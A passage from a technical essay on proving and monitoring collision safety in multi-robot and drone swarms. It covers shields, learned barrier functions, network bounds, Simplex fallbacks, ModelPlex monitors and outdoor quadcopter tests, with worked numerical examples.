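For example, suppose ten robots share a warehouse with ten loops of four stops each. A single shield for the whole warehouse would have to cover 40¹⁰ combinations of positions, or about 10¹⁶. If each loop has its own shield and admits at most three robots, each shield has to track only three robots, each of which is either absent or at one of four stops. That gives 5³ = 125 combinations per shield and 1,250 in total.

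The saving depends on what happens at the borders, because a shield can keep out a fourth robot only if that robot can safely wait outside. Staying put isn't always a safe default. In the warehouse above, a robot that stayed put would block the depot, so the shield would have to select another permitted action.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both kinds of shield in simulation. Both kept the agents safe during learning without making the learned policies worse, and the factored shield worked better with larger groups. This is a strong result for problems with a finite model, but robots that move continuously first need a finite model that represents their movement accurately.

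*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) divides the work by agent using *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which the proof for each agent relies on properties already proved for the others. In a convoy, for example, the second robot can rely on the first never braking harder than an agreed limit, and the third can rely on the second. This is simplest when the dependencies don't form a circle. The agents can then also train in order, each alongside others that have already finished training.

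### Neural barrier functions

Shields need a list of states, and the hand-written barrier function for two robots needs a formula for their braking distance. Engineers may have neither for a drone that navigates by laser scans. They can instead train one neural network as a barrier function *h* and another as the controller.

The training conditions come from barrier theory:

- At states labelled safe, *h* must be at least zero.
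- At states that count as collisions, *h* must be negative.
- Under the learned controller, *h* must satisfy the barrier condition, for example dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The program samples many states and adds up how far the networks violate these conditions. Training adjusts the networks' weights to reduce this total, called the *training loss*.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied this to groups in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*. Each agent has a barrier value that depends on its own state and its neighbours' states. The network combines the neighbours' states in a way that doesn't depend on their order or number, so the same weights work in a group of any size. The researchers trained with eight agents and tested with up to 1,024.

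*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) represents the group as a graph that links each agent to whatever it senses nearby, including laser measurements of obstacles. It shows that a single graph barrier function can prove safety for any number of agents if the function meets the required conditions everywhere. In simulation, the trained controllers beat the best hand-written barrier method by up to 20% with up to 256 agents, and leading reinforcement-learning methods by up to 40% with 1,024 agents.

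GCBF+ needs a known motion model to calculate how *h* changes. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by learning from sampled steps. Its method also learns to do the task well, instead of starting from a controller that already does. It had safety rates as high as the most conservative methods in the comparison, and performed the task as well as methods that ignored safety.

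### Why a low loss or a high success rate is not a proof

The theorem behind these methods requires the conditions to hold at every state. A training loss of zero shows only that they held at the sampled states, and in practice the loss is rarely exactly zero. The trained network is therefore only a candidate barrier function. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody has yet verified the graph barriers that scale to over a thousand agents.

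In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, for example, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained policies to imitate a safety filter. One set of policies had a collision in 0.7% of test episodes with five robots and four obstacles, and in 16.3% with sixteen robots and two obstacles. The training loss was 0.012 in both cases because the training had not changed.

The meaning of a success rate also depends on whether it counts robots or runs. If 99% of 1,024 robots avoid collisions, about ten robots collide in every run, whereas if 99% of runs are collision-free, one run in a hundred has a collision. Even 300 test runs without a collision are only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that collisions occur in fewer than about 1% of runs like those tested.

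Garg and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. They say that shielding guarantees safety both in theory and in practice, while learned barriers and reinforcement learning with safety constraints guarantee it only in theory. By "in practice" they mean that the assumptions behind the guarantee actually hold.

### Bounding a network's output

To prove something about a network, a verifier can calculate limits on its output over a whole region of inputs. Take a tiny network that sets a robot's speed *v* in m/s from the distance *x* in metres to a stationary obstacle:

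v = 0.5 + max(0, x − 2) − max(0, x − 3)

The two "max" terms are its units. Suppose the robot can brake at 2 m/s² and must stop at least 1 m from the obstacle. It needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s, so we want to prove that *v* never exceeds 2 m/s when the obstacle is between 2 and 4 m away.

The simplest method calculates a range for each unit and then combines the ranges as if the units were independent:

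| Distance | First unit | Second unit | Calculated range of *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 m | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 to 3 m | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 3 to 3.5 m | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| 3.5 to 4 m | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.0 to 2.0 |

The calculation in the first row does not prove the limit because it combines the largest value of the first unit with the smallest value of the second, which occur at different distances. Dividing the region into three, as in the other rows, proves that *v* is at most 2 m/s everywhere. This bound is still loose, since the true maximum is 1.5 m/s.

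An exact method tracks which units are active (above zero). Wherever that pattern stays the same, the network is a linear formula. Each unit is either active or not, so 512 units have up to 2⁵¹² patterns, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Verifiers can handle real networks because few of these patterns occur in a small region of inputs, but the number tends to grow quickly as the region grows.

To prove that the robots stay apart, the verifier must combine the network with the robot's motion and check the barrier condition, because a speed limit alone isn't enough. If the neighbours also have learned controllers, the verifier needs limits on their outputs too.

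### Counterexamples, samples and statistics

Some methods alternate between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a barrier function, and the verifier searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions the function must meet. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and tries again. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the barrier function is valid. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) describes verifiers that run this check using *satisfiability modulo theories*, a technique for deciding whether any numbers satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The loop may never end, because fixing one counterexample can create another.

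A second approach uses closely spaced samples. If a quantity can change by at most 3 units per metre, and it is at least 0.3 at a sampled point, it cannot become negative within 10 cm of that point. With enough samples, these areas cover the whole region, which guarantees that the quantity is not negative anywhere in it, provided the limit on how fast the quantity changes is correct.

Strong and colleagues improve on this by giving the barrier function a simple shape. They divide the state space into triangles, or their equivalent in higher dimensions, and make the function linear on each. They prove that the barrier condition holds throughout a triangle if it holds at each corner with a margin of more than

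b × L × c

Here *b* is an upper bound on the slope of the barrier function, *L* is an upper bound on how strongly a change in state or command affects the next state, and *c* is the largest distance between the corner samples, including their commands. With b = 2, L = 1.1 and c = 0.05, the margin is 0.11. The method needs no equations of motion, but it needs a valid value for *L*. Adding the condition to the training loss instead would make it a soft constraint, which the trained network might violate.

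The demonstrations of the method use systems with two state variables. Describing the relative position and velocity of two robots on a floor takes four variables, and describing those of three robots takes eight. At 100 samples per variable, two robots require 10⁸ samples and three require 10¹⁶.

Statistical checks avoid this growth but give a weaker result. As with simulated runs, finding no violation in 10,000 randomly sampled states shows only that at most about 0.03% of states are violating, with 95% confidence. A robot that passes through 1,000 states from the same distribution in a run could still have up to a 30% chance of reaching a violating one. The states it visits may also differ from the sampled ones, particularly if its controller tends to steer it into rare situations.

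Researchers have thus tested much larger groups of agents than they have verified. One exception is the 2024 method by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, which can verify a requirement for any number of agents. However, the networks in their method only interpret what the agents observe, while an ordinary program chooses the actions. The requirements also cover a limited number of steps, and the example is a simple guarding game. Proofs for many vehicles in continuous motion, such as the one for Xu and colleagues' roundabout filter, usually cover the filter but not the network behind it.

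### Training with a filter and deploying without it

Running a filter takes time at every step. Gadipudi and colleagues measured 16.9 milliseconds per step for a central filter with 20 robots, a third of the time available, not including the time to collect every robot's state. A learned policy needed only 0.6 milliseconds per robot, so they wanted to keep the filter during training and remove it afterwards.

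Simply removing the safety filter after training is unsafe. One standard algorithm had collisions in 98% of episodes without it. During training, the filter can correct a command to drive into a neighbour and a command to pass just beside it to the same movement, so training doesn't teach the controller that the first is dangerous. The training data also contain few near-collisions, because the filter prevents them.

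In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) addressed the first problem by also rewarding the policy for meeting the barrier condition. Their humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Their theorem assumes that the controller satisfies the barrier condition, so the evidence that the trained policy does so comes from experiments with one robot. When Gadipudi and colleagues applied the method to three simulated robots that control their acceleration, 23–67% of episodes had a collision.

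Their own method has two parts. First, the policy learns only from the commands that the filter let through. Second, the researchers make up near-collisions, compute the filter's response to each, and train the policy to copy those responses, so no robot has to be put in danger to produce this data.

For robots that control their velocity directly, they prove how much safety remains. Let ν be the amount by which the policy breaks the barrier condition, in m/s. In each time step Δt, the barrier value then obeys

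h_next ≥ (1 − αΔt) h − Δt ν

The first term shrinks any earlier shortfall, so errors don't keep adding up. If ν never exceeds some limit, *h* falls below zero by at most that limit divided by α. In the simulations, α is 3 and the robots keep a 20 cm margin from each other. A policy that breaks the condition by up to 0.3 m/s therefore uses at most 10 cm of the margin, and a collision requires a violation of at least 0.6 m/s.

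The theorem doesn't establish that ν stays below the limit. For that, the researchers derive a bound on the chance of a collision with a given obstacle at a given step:

probability ≤ C × (average of ν²) / (αρ)²

Here ρ is the margin for obstacles, 7.5 cm, and *C* is an upper bound on how much more often any kind of state occurs in deployment than in the training samples. A new floor plan or busier traffic could make the old value of *C* wrong.

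The researchers audited 75 trained policies and found no case that contradicted their inequalities, but the bound is too loose to be of much practical use. For the policies with five robots, the audit gives a typical ν of 0.05 m/s and a *C* of at most 0.83 for obstacles. With these values, the bound is about 4% per step. Its sum passes 100% after 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, although only 0.7% of episodes had a collision.

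Even this bound doesn't apply to robots that control their acceleration, which is closer to how real vehicles work. For these robots, the error from acting only every 0.05 seconds can use up 8 to 10 cm of a 10 cm margin. The researchers therefore rely on tests instead.

In tests, policies that used only local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, 300 in each of six settings. Policies that received the full scene had collisions in 7–8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles, because they cut through narrow gaps where the local-sensing policies waited. Acceleration-controlled policies trained with three robots also had no collisions in groups of up to eight, but with twenty robots in random layouts, 3.3% of episodes had a collision. In 17 of 18 flights with up to five real quadrotors, every quadrotor reached its goal without contact.

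Removing the filter leaves a conditional guarantee for simplified robots and good test evidence for more realistic ones. This might be enough for small drones in a closed room, but not where a collision could injure somebody.

A related approach uses the barrier condition only as a reward. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) found that this worked better at a simulated intersection than rewards based on distance or time to collision. In later tests by Xu and colleagues, vehicles had 0.71 collisions per kilometre with the barrier reward and 0.86 with the time-to-collision reward on the map used for training, but 1.61 and 1.27 respectively on an unfamiliar map. A reward that looked ahead until every vehicle had stopped lowered the rate to 0.05 on the familiar map, but only to 0.59 on the unfamiliar one.

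### Does a proof survive a weight update?

If the controller keeps learning after deployment, whether the proof still holds depends on what was proved. A proof about Perkins and Barto's set of controllers, a shield or a run-time filter covers every policy, so it remains valid after any change to the weights.

Xu and colleagues took policies that collided often and continued training them with their standstill filter in place, on both familiar and unfamiliar maps. No vehicle collided in any of the 20 training runs, whereas unfiltered training with the original reward averaged 2.29 collisions per kilometre. The policies also lost some reward whenever the filter changed a command, so they learned to need it less. The share of commands it changed fell from 13.7% before this training to 6.1% afterwards.

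The researchers then removed the filter and found that the collision rate had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, a large improvement but still about one collision every 25 kilometres. The filter's proof did not cover the policy itself, so it gave no guarantee without the filter.

A proof about a particular network is different, because an update produces a network that nobody has checked. Engineers can cover small updates in advance if the proof has margin to spare. In the speed network above, suppose learning may shift each of the three numbers that produce the output (0.5, 1 and −1) by up to ε. The units are at most 2 and 1, so the speed changes by at most

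ε × (1 + 2 + 1) = 4ε

The true maximum is 1.5 m/s and the limit is 2 m/s, so any shift up to 0.125 is safe. But the proven maximum in the table is 2.0 m/s, which leaves no room for an update. Dividing the region into 10 cm intervals takes longer to compute, but it lowers the proven maximum to 1.6 m/s, so the proof of safety still holds after shifts of up to 0.1.

In a realistic network, the weights have much less room to change. Suppose 256 units feed the output and each gives at most 1. To keep the change in output below 0.5 m/s, each output weight can shift by no more than about 0.002. Gadipudi and colleagues train with a learning rate of 0.0006, which is roughly how far a weight can move in one update. Three or four updates in the same direction could therefore reach the limit, even if the earlier layers stayed fixed. For continued learning, it is more realistic to test each new version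 offline, verify it if possible, and install it only if it passes.

### When the neighbours learn too

A proof about robot A can also become invalid when A's own weights stay the same. If the proof used robot B's trained network to predict B's actions, it no longer applies after any update to B. Test results for A have the same weakness, because B may learn to enter gaps it used to leave free, which puts A in situations its tests didn't cover.

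To fix this, A's proof can rely on a limit that B must respect however B's network changes. Gadipudi and colleagues provide such a limit for robots that control their velocity. They assign each robot in a pair half of the barrier condition, and the two don't collide as long as their violations add up to less than 0.6 m/s. Both robots can therefore learn independently if each keeps its violation below 0.3 m/s.

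Without fixed limits, two updates that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose robot A's violation is at most 0.25 m/s and robot B's is at most 0.20 m/s. If only A's limit rises to 0.35, or only B's rises to 0.30, the total is 0.55, which is acceptable. But if both robots install their updates on the same night, the total is 0.65 and the proof no longer holds, even though each robot checked its update against the other's old version. Gordon's rovers had to take turns learning for much the same reason.

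## Checking safety during operation and switching to a fallback

Engineers cannot check every change in advance (a brake can wear without warning, for example), so they also check robots during operation. A *runtime monitor* checks whether the running system satisfies a property or a model's assumptions. A *fallback controller* is a simpler, verified controller that takes over when the monitor can no longer confirm that the main controller is safe.

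### The Simplex architecture

The best-known way to combine the two is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed for a single machine. It repeats the same steps in every control period, for example every 0.1 seconds:

1. The main controller, which may be a neural network that is still learning, proposes a command.
2. A decision module works out which states the system could be in by the next check.
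3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from all those states, the motors carry out the command.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback, starting from that state, keeps the system within its safety limits from then on. The decision module must switch to the fallback while every state the system could reach within one control period is still recoverable. If it waited until the current state was unrecoverable, the fallback could no longer guarantee that the system stays within those limits.

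Take two robots that approach each other head-on, with a closing speed *c* and a combined braking limit *a*, and that must stay at least *D* apart. In the worst case, both main controllers accelerate towards the other robot for a whole period η before anything intervenes. The main controllers may therefore stay in charge only if the distance *d* satisfies

d ≥ D + cη + ½aη² + (c + aη)² / (2a)

The second and third terms are the distance the robots close during the period, and the last is their braking distance from the higher speed. With c = 6 m/s, a = 4 m/s² and D = 1 m, the robots need 5.5 m if they brake at once, as before. The fallback has to take over at 6.74 m if checks run every 0.1 seconds, and at 12.5 m if they run every 0.5 seconds.

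Like a barrier-based filter, Simplex allows learning to change the main controller without affecting the proof, but it replaces the whole controller instead of slightly adjusting each command. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends Simplex for machines with little computing power, partly because filters can make commands fluctuate rapidly. It also notes that checking one period ahead takes very little computation, but becomes overcautious if the known set of recoverable states is too small.

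Looking further ahead also makes a robot more cautious. In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a decision module checks a drone's next few waypoints and switches to the fallback if one is too close to a wall. The more waypoints it checks, the farther the drone stays from the walls.

### A decision module for every robot

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which each robot has its own decision module and fallback, and switches independently of the others. The decision module uses the barrier function *h* for each pair of robots. It switches to the fallback when *h* is smaller than the most *h* could fall in one period. It switches back to the main controller when *h* is greater than *m* times that amount for every neighbour, where *m* is greater than 1.

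The proof has to cover pairs in which only one robot has switched to its fallback. While robot A is using its main controller, A's decision module has allowed for the worst accelerations by both robots, so it doesn't matter which controller B is using. If both robots are using their fallbacks, each enforces half of the pair's barrier condition.

The published rule calculates how fast *h* could fall at the start of the period, but *h* falls faster as the robots approach. For the head-on pair, the rule switches at 6.70 m instead of 6.74 m. With a half-second period, it switches at 11.8 m instead of 12.5 m, which is a serious error. A larger margin would correct this.

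Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated robots that followed ordinary flocking rules, which don't guarantee that robots avoid each other. Without the decision modules, the flock took about 40 seconds to settle, and robots repeatedly came too close to each other before then. In a second run from the same starting positions, the decision modules kept robots from ever coming too close, and the flock settled in about 18 seconds. The fallbacks controlled the robots for only 2.47% of the time, or about 1.2 seconds per robot in a 50-second run.

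The proof assumes that all the robots are of the same kind, run the same decision module, and sense their neighbours accurately. It also assumes that the fallback always has a safe command. Mehmood and colleagues define recoverable states pair by pair, so a robot between two others can have no safe command even when its state is recoverable with respect to each of them.

### Handing control back

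The factor *m* keeps the system from switching back and forth at every check. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead requires a minimum time in fallback, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable on its own. In Mehmood and colleagues' simulation of a small electricity grid, every switch caused a sudden change in voltage, but the voltage stayed within its limits.

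A delay before handing back control doesn't guarantee progress. Two robots that would deadlock under a safety filter can instead repeatedly approach each other and brake without ever passing.

### Does the fallback need a proof?

When a fighter aircraft is about to hit the ground, the Auto GCAS system switches to a fixed fallback manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and then pulls it up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses this example and describes two schools of thought. One puts most of the verification effort into the fallback, the monitor and the switching rule, while the other requires no proof about the fallback in advance.

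*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks proposed commands while the system runs, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally produced unsafe commands. The safety proof depends on the runtime check. If the check doesn't finish in time, the system must have a stored sequence of commands that has already passed.

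In either case, some part of the system must still run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If the decision module runs on the same computer as the main controller, one crash can stop both.

### ModelPlex: monitors derived from a proof

A decision module designed for braking at 2 m/s² will switch to the fallback too late if the brakes have worn. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses this by using the safety proof to derive monitors that check whether the real system still behaves like the model in the proof.

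Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. The controller sets the flow *f* at least once every ε seconds. If the tank holds *x* litres and has room for *m*, the proof allows any flow that satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

Even at the highest permitted flow, the tank is only just full when the controller next acts. A monitor that checked only the safety property, x ≤ m, would raise an alarm only after the tank had overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer derive three monitors that act earlier. In the table, a 10-litre tank holds 9.6 litres and ε is half a second, so the highest permitted flow is 0.8 litres per second.

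| Monitor | What it checks | Example in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the proof allows the new command | It rejects a flow of 1 litre per second, which would bring the level to 10.1 litres |
| Model monitor | Whether the model can explain the last measured change | After half a second at 0.6 litres per second, the tank should hold 9.9 litres; a reading of 9.8 may mean a leak |
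| Prediction monitor | Whether the next state is safe even with the largest assumed error | If the real flow can exceed the command by 0.1, it rejects 0.8, because the level could reach 10.05 litres |

If a monitor finds a problem, a fallback from the verified model takes over.

To derive the model monitor, Mitsch and Platzer start from two kinds of logical statement. If α* stands for any number of repetitions of the model's control loop, [α*]P means that *P* holds after every run, and ⟨α*⟩P means that it holds after at least one. The safety proof is of the first kind: every run from a safe starting level ends at a safe level. The monitor needs the second kind:

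⟨α*⟩ (the state equals the new measurement)

This says that at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the new one. If it's true, the model could have produced the change, so the safety proof covers it. But the statement contains loops and differential equations, which would take too long to evaluate in a running system. A theorem prover therefore reduces it in advance to simple arithmetic. For the tank, the monitor checks that the flow was within its limits, that neither level was negative, that no more than ε seconds passed, and that

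new level = old level + flow × time

A usable monitor also has to tolerate some error, because real valves and sensors are never exact. Proving that the fallback will act in time requires a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. Without that limit, the monitors still detect departures at each measurement, but the fallback is only a best effort and may act too late.

That limit matters when a robot's brakes are worn. A model monitor, like a filter that learns from data, detects no mismatch while the robot brakes gently, so the first mismatch may appear during an emergency stop. A prediction monitor that allows for the weakest possible braking would prevent this, but it would need the same large gaps as a robust barrier.

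In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend the chain of proofs from the model to the program the robot runs, and test the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. The remaining assumption, which the monitors check during operation, is that the physical surroundings match the model.

### Eight drones that exchange predictions

Few researchers have tested such checks on real swarms outdoors. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley surveyed 330 papers on controlling, verifying or managing robot groups from the previous five years of four conferences. Only 8% of the papers included an outdoor experiment, and only 1% reported flying more than three drones.

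They built eight identical quadcopters, each with a Raspberry Pi computer, a GPS receiver and a low-power radio, and no central computer checks for collisions. Each drone repeats the following steps every half second:

1. It takes its measured position and velocity and adds an error margin to both, which gives a small box of possible present states.
2. It uses a motion model to project the box four seconds ahead. The result is a larger box that should contain its *reachable set*, all the states it could be in during that time.
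3. It broadcasts the box to the other drones.
4. When it receives a box, it discards the box if its four seconds have passed. Otherwise it checks whether the box overlaps its own.
5. If the boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers until a ground station sends an "all clear".

Projecting all four seconds in a single step is quick but produces a box that is much too large. The drone therefore repeats the calculation for about five milliseconds, halving the step length each time. The researchers chose this limit because further refinement made little difference compared with the assumed 1.5 m GPS error.

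A full check takes about 500–520 ms. The radio takes 300–500 ms of that, computing the box about 5 ms, and comparing two boxes less than 1 ms. Two drones closing at 10 m/s get about 5 m closer during one check, or about 10 m closer if they fly head-on at their top speed of 10 m/s each.

Some broadcasts take much longer, though:

| Broadcast time | Distance covered at a closing speed of 10 m/s | Distance covered at 20 m/s |
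|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, typical | 5 m | 10 m |
| 0.97 s, the longest in the first round of flights | 9.7 m | 19 m |
| 2.77 s, the longest in the second round | 28 m | 55 m |

The four-second horizon leaves some room for this. Two drones approaching each other at top speed are about 80 m apart when their boxes first overlap. After a 2.77-second delay, each has just over 12 m left to stop, so it must brake at about 4 m/s².

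### What happens when messages get lost

On average, each drone received only about 60% of the boxes it should have received. If each message has a 40% chance of getting lost, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five arrives is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

Phillips and colleagues therefore want five messages to arrive before a predicted collision. The fifth is sent four periods after the first, where a period is the time between messages. For a horizon *T* and a broadcast delay τ, the period should therefore be at most (T − τ)/4. The paper instead gives (T + τ)/4, which doesn't follow from its preceding equation. With a horizon of 4 seconds and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the published formula allows a period of 1.125 seconds, so the fifth message could be sent 4.5 seconds after the first, half a second after the predicted collision. The corrected formula gives 0.875 seconds, so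 the half-second period the drones actually used was short enough for a typical delay. For a delay of 2.77 seconds, the period would have to be at most about 0.3 seconds.

Even the corrected formula leaves no time to brake after the fifth message. A drone that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop from its top speed, so the last useful message must arrive at least one second earlier. The maximum period is then 0.625 seconds for a typical delay, but only about 0.06 seconds for the longest delay.

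Message losses may not be independent either. A drone's body can block its antenna during a turn, or another transmitter can drown out several messages in a row. In such cases the chance of missing five messages is much higher than 1%.

The published algorithm acts only when a box arrives, so a drone never brakes because messages are missing. A stricter rule would make a drone brake whenever it lacked a current box from any neighbour. If losses were independent, a drone with seven neighbours would miss eight messages in a row (four seconds' worth) from one of them about 20 times an hour. The swarm would therefore keep stopping unnecessarily unless it had better radios.

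### The flights and their results

The campaign had 140 drone flights, including six swarm flights with all eight drones. The drones flew a tracking mission over an area of 7,800 m² until the ground station sent them all to the same point at the same height to force a collision. As they sped up, their boxes grew and began to overlap, and the drones braked. The system detected all 140 collisions an average of 3.2 seconds before they would have happened, and the drones avoided every one.

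This is impressive evidence, especially with so many lost messages. But a system that misses one collision in a hundred would still have about a 24% chance of detecting all 140. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, although a single command sent several drones towards the same point.

The flights also exposed a fault in the software, which started refining the box again whenever any time remained, even if there wasn't enough to finish. Computing a box could therefore take 16 milliseconds instead of five. Phillips and colleagues made the software predict how long the next refinement would take, which brought the longest time down to 5.3 milliseconds.

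The paper gives no rate of false alarms, but it shows that a rough calculation can cause them. The boxes of two drones overlapped after one millisecond of computing, but not after 50 milliseconds. False alarms can also occur because each box covers the whole four seconds at once. Suppose two drones fly in single file at 10 m/s, 20 m apart. The rear drone's box reaches at least 40 m ahead and includes the leader, so the system raises an alarm even though the gap never shrinks. The researchers want drones to fly closer together than aircraft collision-avoidance systems allow, but this method would make that difficult at high speed. They planned the tracking mission to contain no manoeuvre that should trigger an alarm, so it was not a hard test for false alarms.

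### Are the boxes large enough?

The guarantee requires each box to contain every position the drone could reach. The motion model, however, assumes that the drone keeps its present velocity:

position after *h* seconds = present position + velocity × h

Each box allows for velocity errors of 1.5 m/s, or 6 m over four seconds, plus 1.5 m for GPS errors. A drone that accelerates sideways at 2 m/s² moves 16 m in that time and ends up well outside its box. The boxes are therefore predictions with an error margin, not true bounds on where the drones can go. In practice, sending a new box every half second corrects most of the error, but only if the other drones receive it.

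A bound that allowed for any acceleration would solve this problem but cause more false alarms. If a drone can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction, two hovering drones would have to be over 32 m apart to keep their boxes from overlapping. To keep the boxes small, each drone could instead broadcast its planned path and be required to follow it until it broadcasts a change.

The GPS margin is also only an assumption. Near a tall building, reflected signals can cause errors of more than 1.5 m, and the drone then draws its box around the wrong place. Comparing boxes can't reveal the error, because all the positions come from GPS.

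ModelPlex suggests a way to check both assumptions. Each drone could save its last box and test whether its next measured position lies inside. If it does not, the motion model or a measurement was wrong, and the drone could enlarge its boxes or slow down. This check would detect sudden jumps in GPS position but not a slow drift.

### When many agents fall back at once

A quadcopter can stop in mid-air, which makes braking a good fallback for the eight drones. But a drone brakes only if it receives a box. If two drones approach head-on and one message gets lost, one drone stops in the path of the other, which continues at full speed until it receives a later message.

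Stopping a robot can also endanger the one behind it if that robot can't stop in time. Suppose two warehouse robots drive in line at 3 m/s. The leader's fallback brakes at 2 m/s² and stops it within 2.25 m. The follower reacts 0.2 seconds later, and its worn brakes slow it at only 1 m/s², so it needs 5.1 m. The gap shrinks by 2.85 m, so the robots collide if they were closer than that when the leader began braking.

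*A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lets each agent switch to its fallback independently, but notes that the agents often need to agree on their fallback manoeuvres in advance. The paper shows that the probability of having no collision is at least

1 − (1 − p) × (sum of ρ over all pairs)

Here ρ is the chance that a pair breaches its safety margin, and *p* is the chance that the fallback then succeeds. Eight drones form 28 pairs. With ρ = 1% for each pair and p = 95%, the probability of no collision is at least 98.6%. But if many drones switch to the fallback at once and get in each other's way, *p* may be much lower than in a test with two drones. If *p* drops to 50%, the lower bound falls to 86%.

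A better solution is to check the fallbacks against each other before any agent needs them. In *R3R* (2025), every agent commits to and broadcasts a path that ends in a manoeuvre it can safely continue forever. It may replace that path only with one that avoids its neighbours' committed paths. If all the agents abandon their plans at once, each still has a path that doesn't conflict with the others. This works only if the agents can follow their paths accurately and know their neighbours' current commitments, which would be hard with radios that lose 40% of messages.

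*GAMBIT* (2026) uses the same idea for robots that can stop. Each robot starts at rest and accepts a movement only if it could still stop afterwards without a collision. If no such movement is available, the robot follows the stopping path it saved at the previous step. The driverless-car software in *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks recovery manoeuvres before using them, but if none passes, the car brakes without the same assurance.

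A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed what can happen when a whole fleet switches to its fallback at once. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that a substation fire knocked out traffic lights and groups of driverless Waymo taxis stood still at junctions. The cars were supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation, many stopped and waited for remote staff, who were overloaded.

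The cars made almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up a fire crew on its way to the substation. A stop that is safe for one car can become dangerous when hundreds of cars stop for the same reason. The drones' need for an "all clear" from a ground station could cause a similar bottleneck in a much larger swarm.

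### Physics below, a monitor above

Diana Spears proposed a similar division of work in her interview with Muehlhauser. A physics-based controller would move the robots, and a monitor above it would provide strict guarantees where the task needs them. She describes this as a more sophisticated version of her group's 1999 design with a global observer.

She prefers runtime checks mainly because full proofs are hard to scale up. A collision monitor checks only the present state and what could happen in the next moment, so it can check robots pair by pair instead of searching every joint state. It can also react to unannounced changes, whereas incremental reverification requires knowing which part of the plan changed.

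Because the physics-based layer corrects small disturbances, the monitor should rarely have to switch to the fallback. Mehmood and colleagues' flock has a similar design, since its main controller also pushes neighbours apart and pulls them together. The flock spent little time in fallback, which suggests that the two layers can work well together, at least in simulation.

The 1999 observer could not prevent collisions by itself, because it intervened only after alerts had been too frequent for too long. If it waited five seconds, two robots closing at 6 m/s would get 30 m closer. A swarm would therefore need a fast collision monitor on every robot and a slower global monitor for problems such as a formation breaking up.

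Spears also wants monitoring and emergency shutoff to be separate from the robot's main control and communications, so that attackers cannot tamper with these safety functions. This conflicts with the design in the drone study, where the monitor depends on radio messages from the other drones. Sensing neighbours directly would avoid the conflict, but the monitor could then act only on what the robot's own sensors detect.

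The case against relying on monitors is that they may detect a fault too late for the system to recover. A drone can stop and hover, but an aeroplane close to stalling may have no safe manoeuvre left. Three robots can pass every pairwise check even though a collision has become unavoidable. A monitor also can't establish from a finite observation that a parcel will never arrive. Model checking can find such design faults before deployment, as it did with the alpha algorithm.

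Runtime checks also require proofs that the fallback works, that the states classed as recoverable are recoverable, and that the switch happens in time. These proofs are much easier than a proof about a learned controller, but they depend on the assumed limits for braking and radio delay. I think Spears's arrangement is the better choice for a swarm of drones that can hover. If the vehicles cannot stop safely, engineers should prove as much as possible before the first flight.

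## Testing the models on real robots and building the safety case

The proofs assume limits on braking and radio delay, and only tests on real drones can show whether the drones stay within them. The results also go into the safety case, which the operator uses to convince regulators and customers that the drones are safe.

*Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher, 2018) discusses the *reality gap*, the difficulty of transferring a model of a robot's surroundings to the real world. Adding detail to the model can narrow the gap, but often makes the model too complex to check. Engineers can instead compare several simpler versions of a system with each other and with the robots. *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2019) does this for robots that work with people. It combines model checking,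 simulation and testing, so that each technique can expose mistakes in the others.

### One cloakroom, four versions

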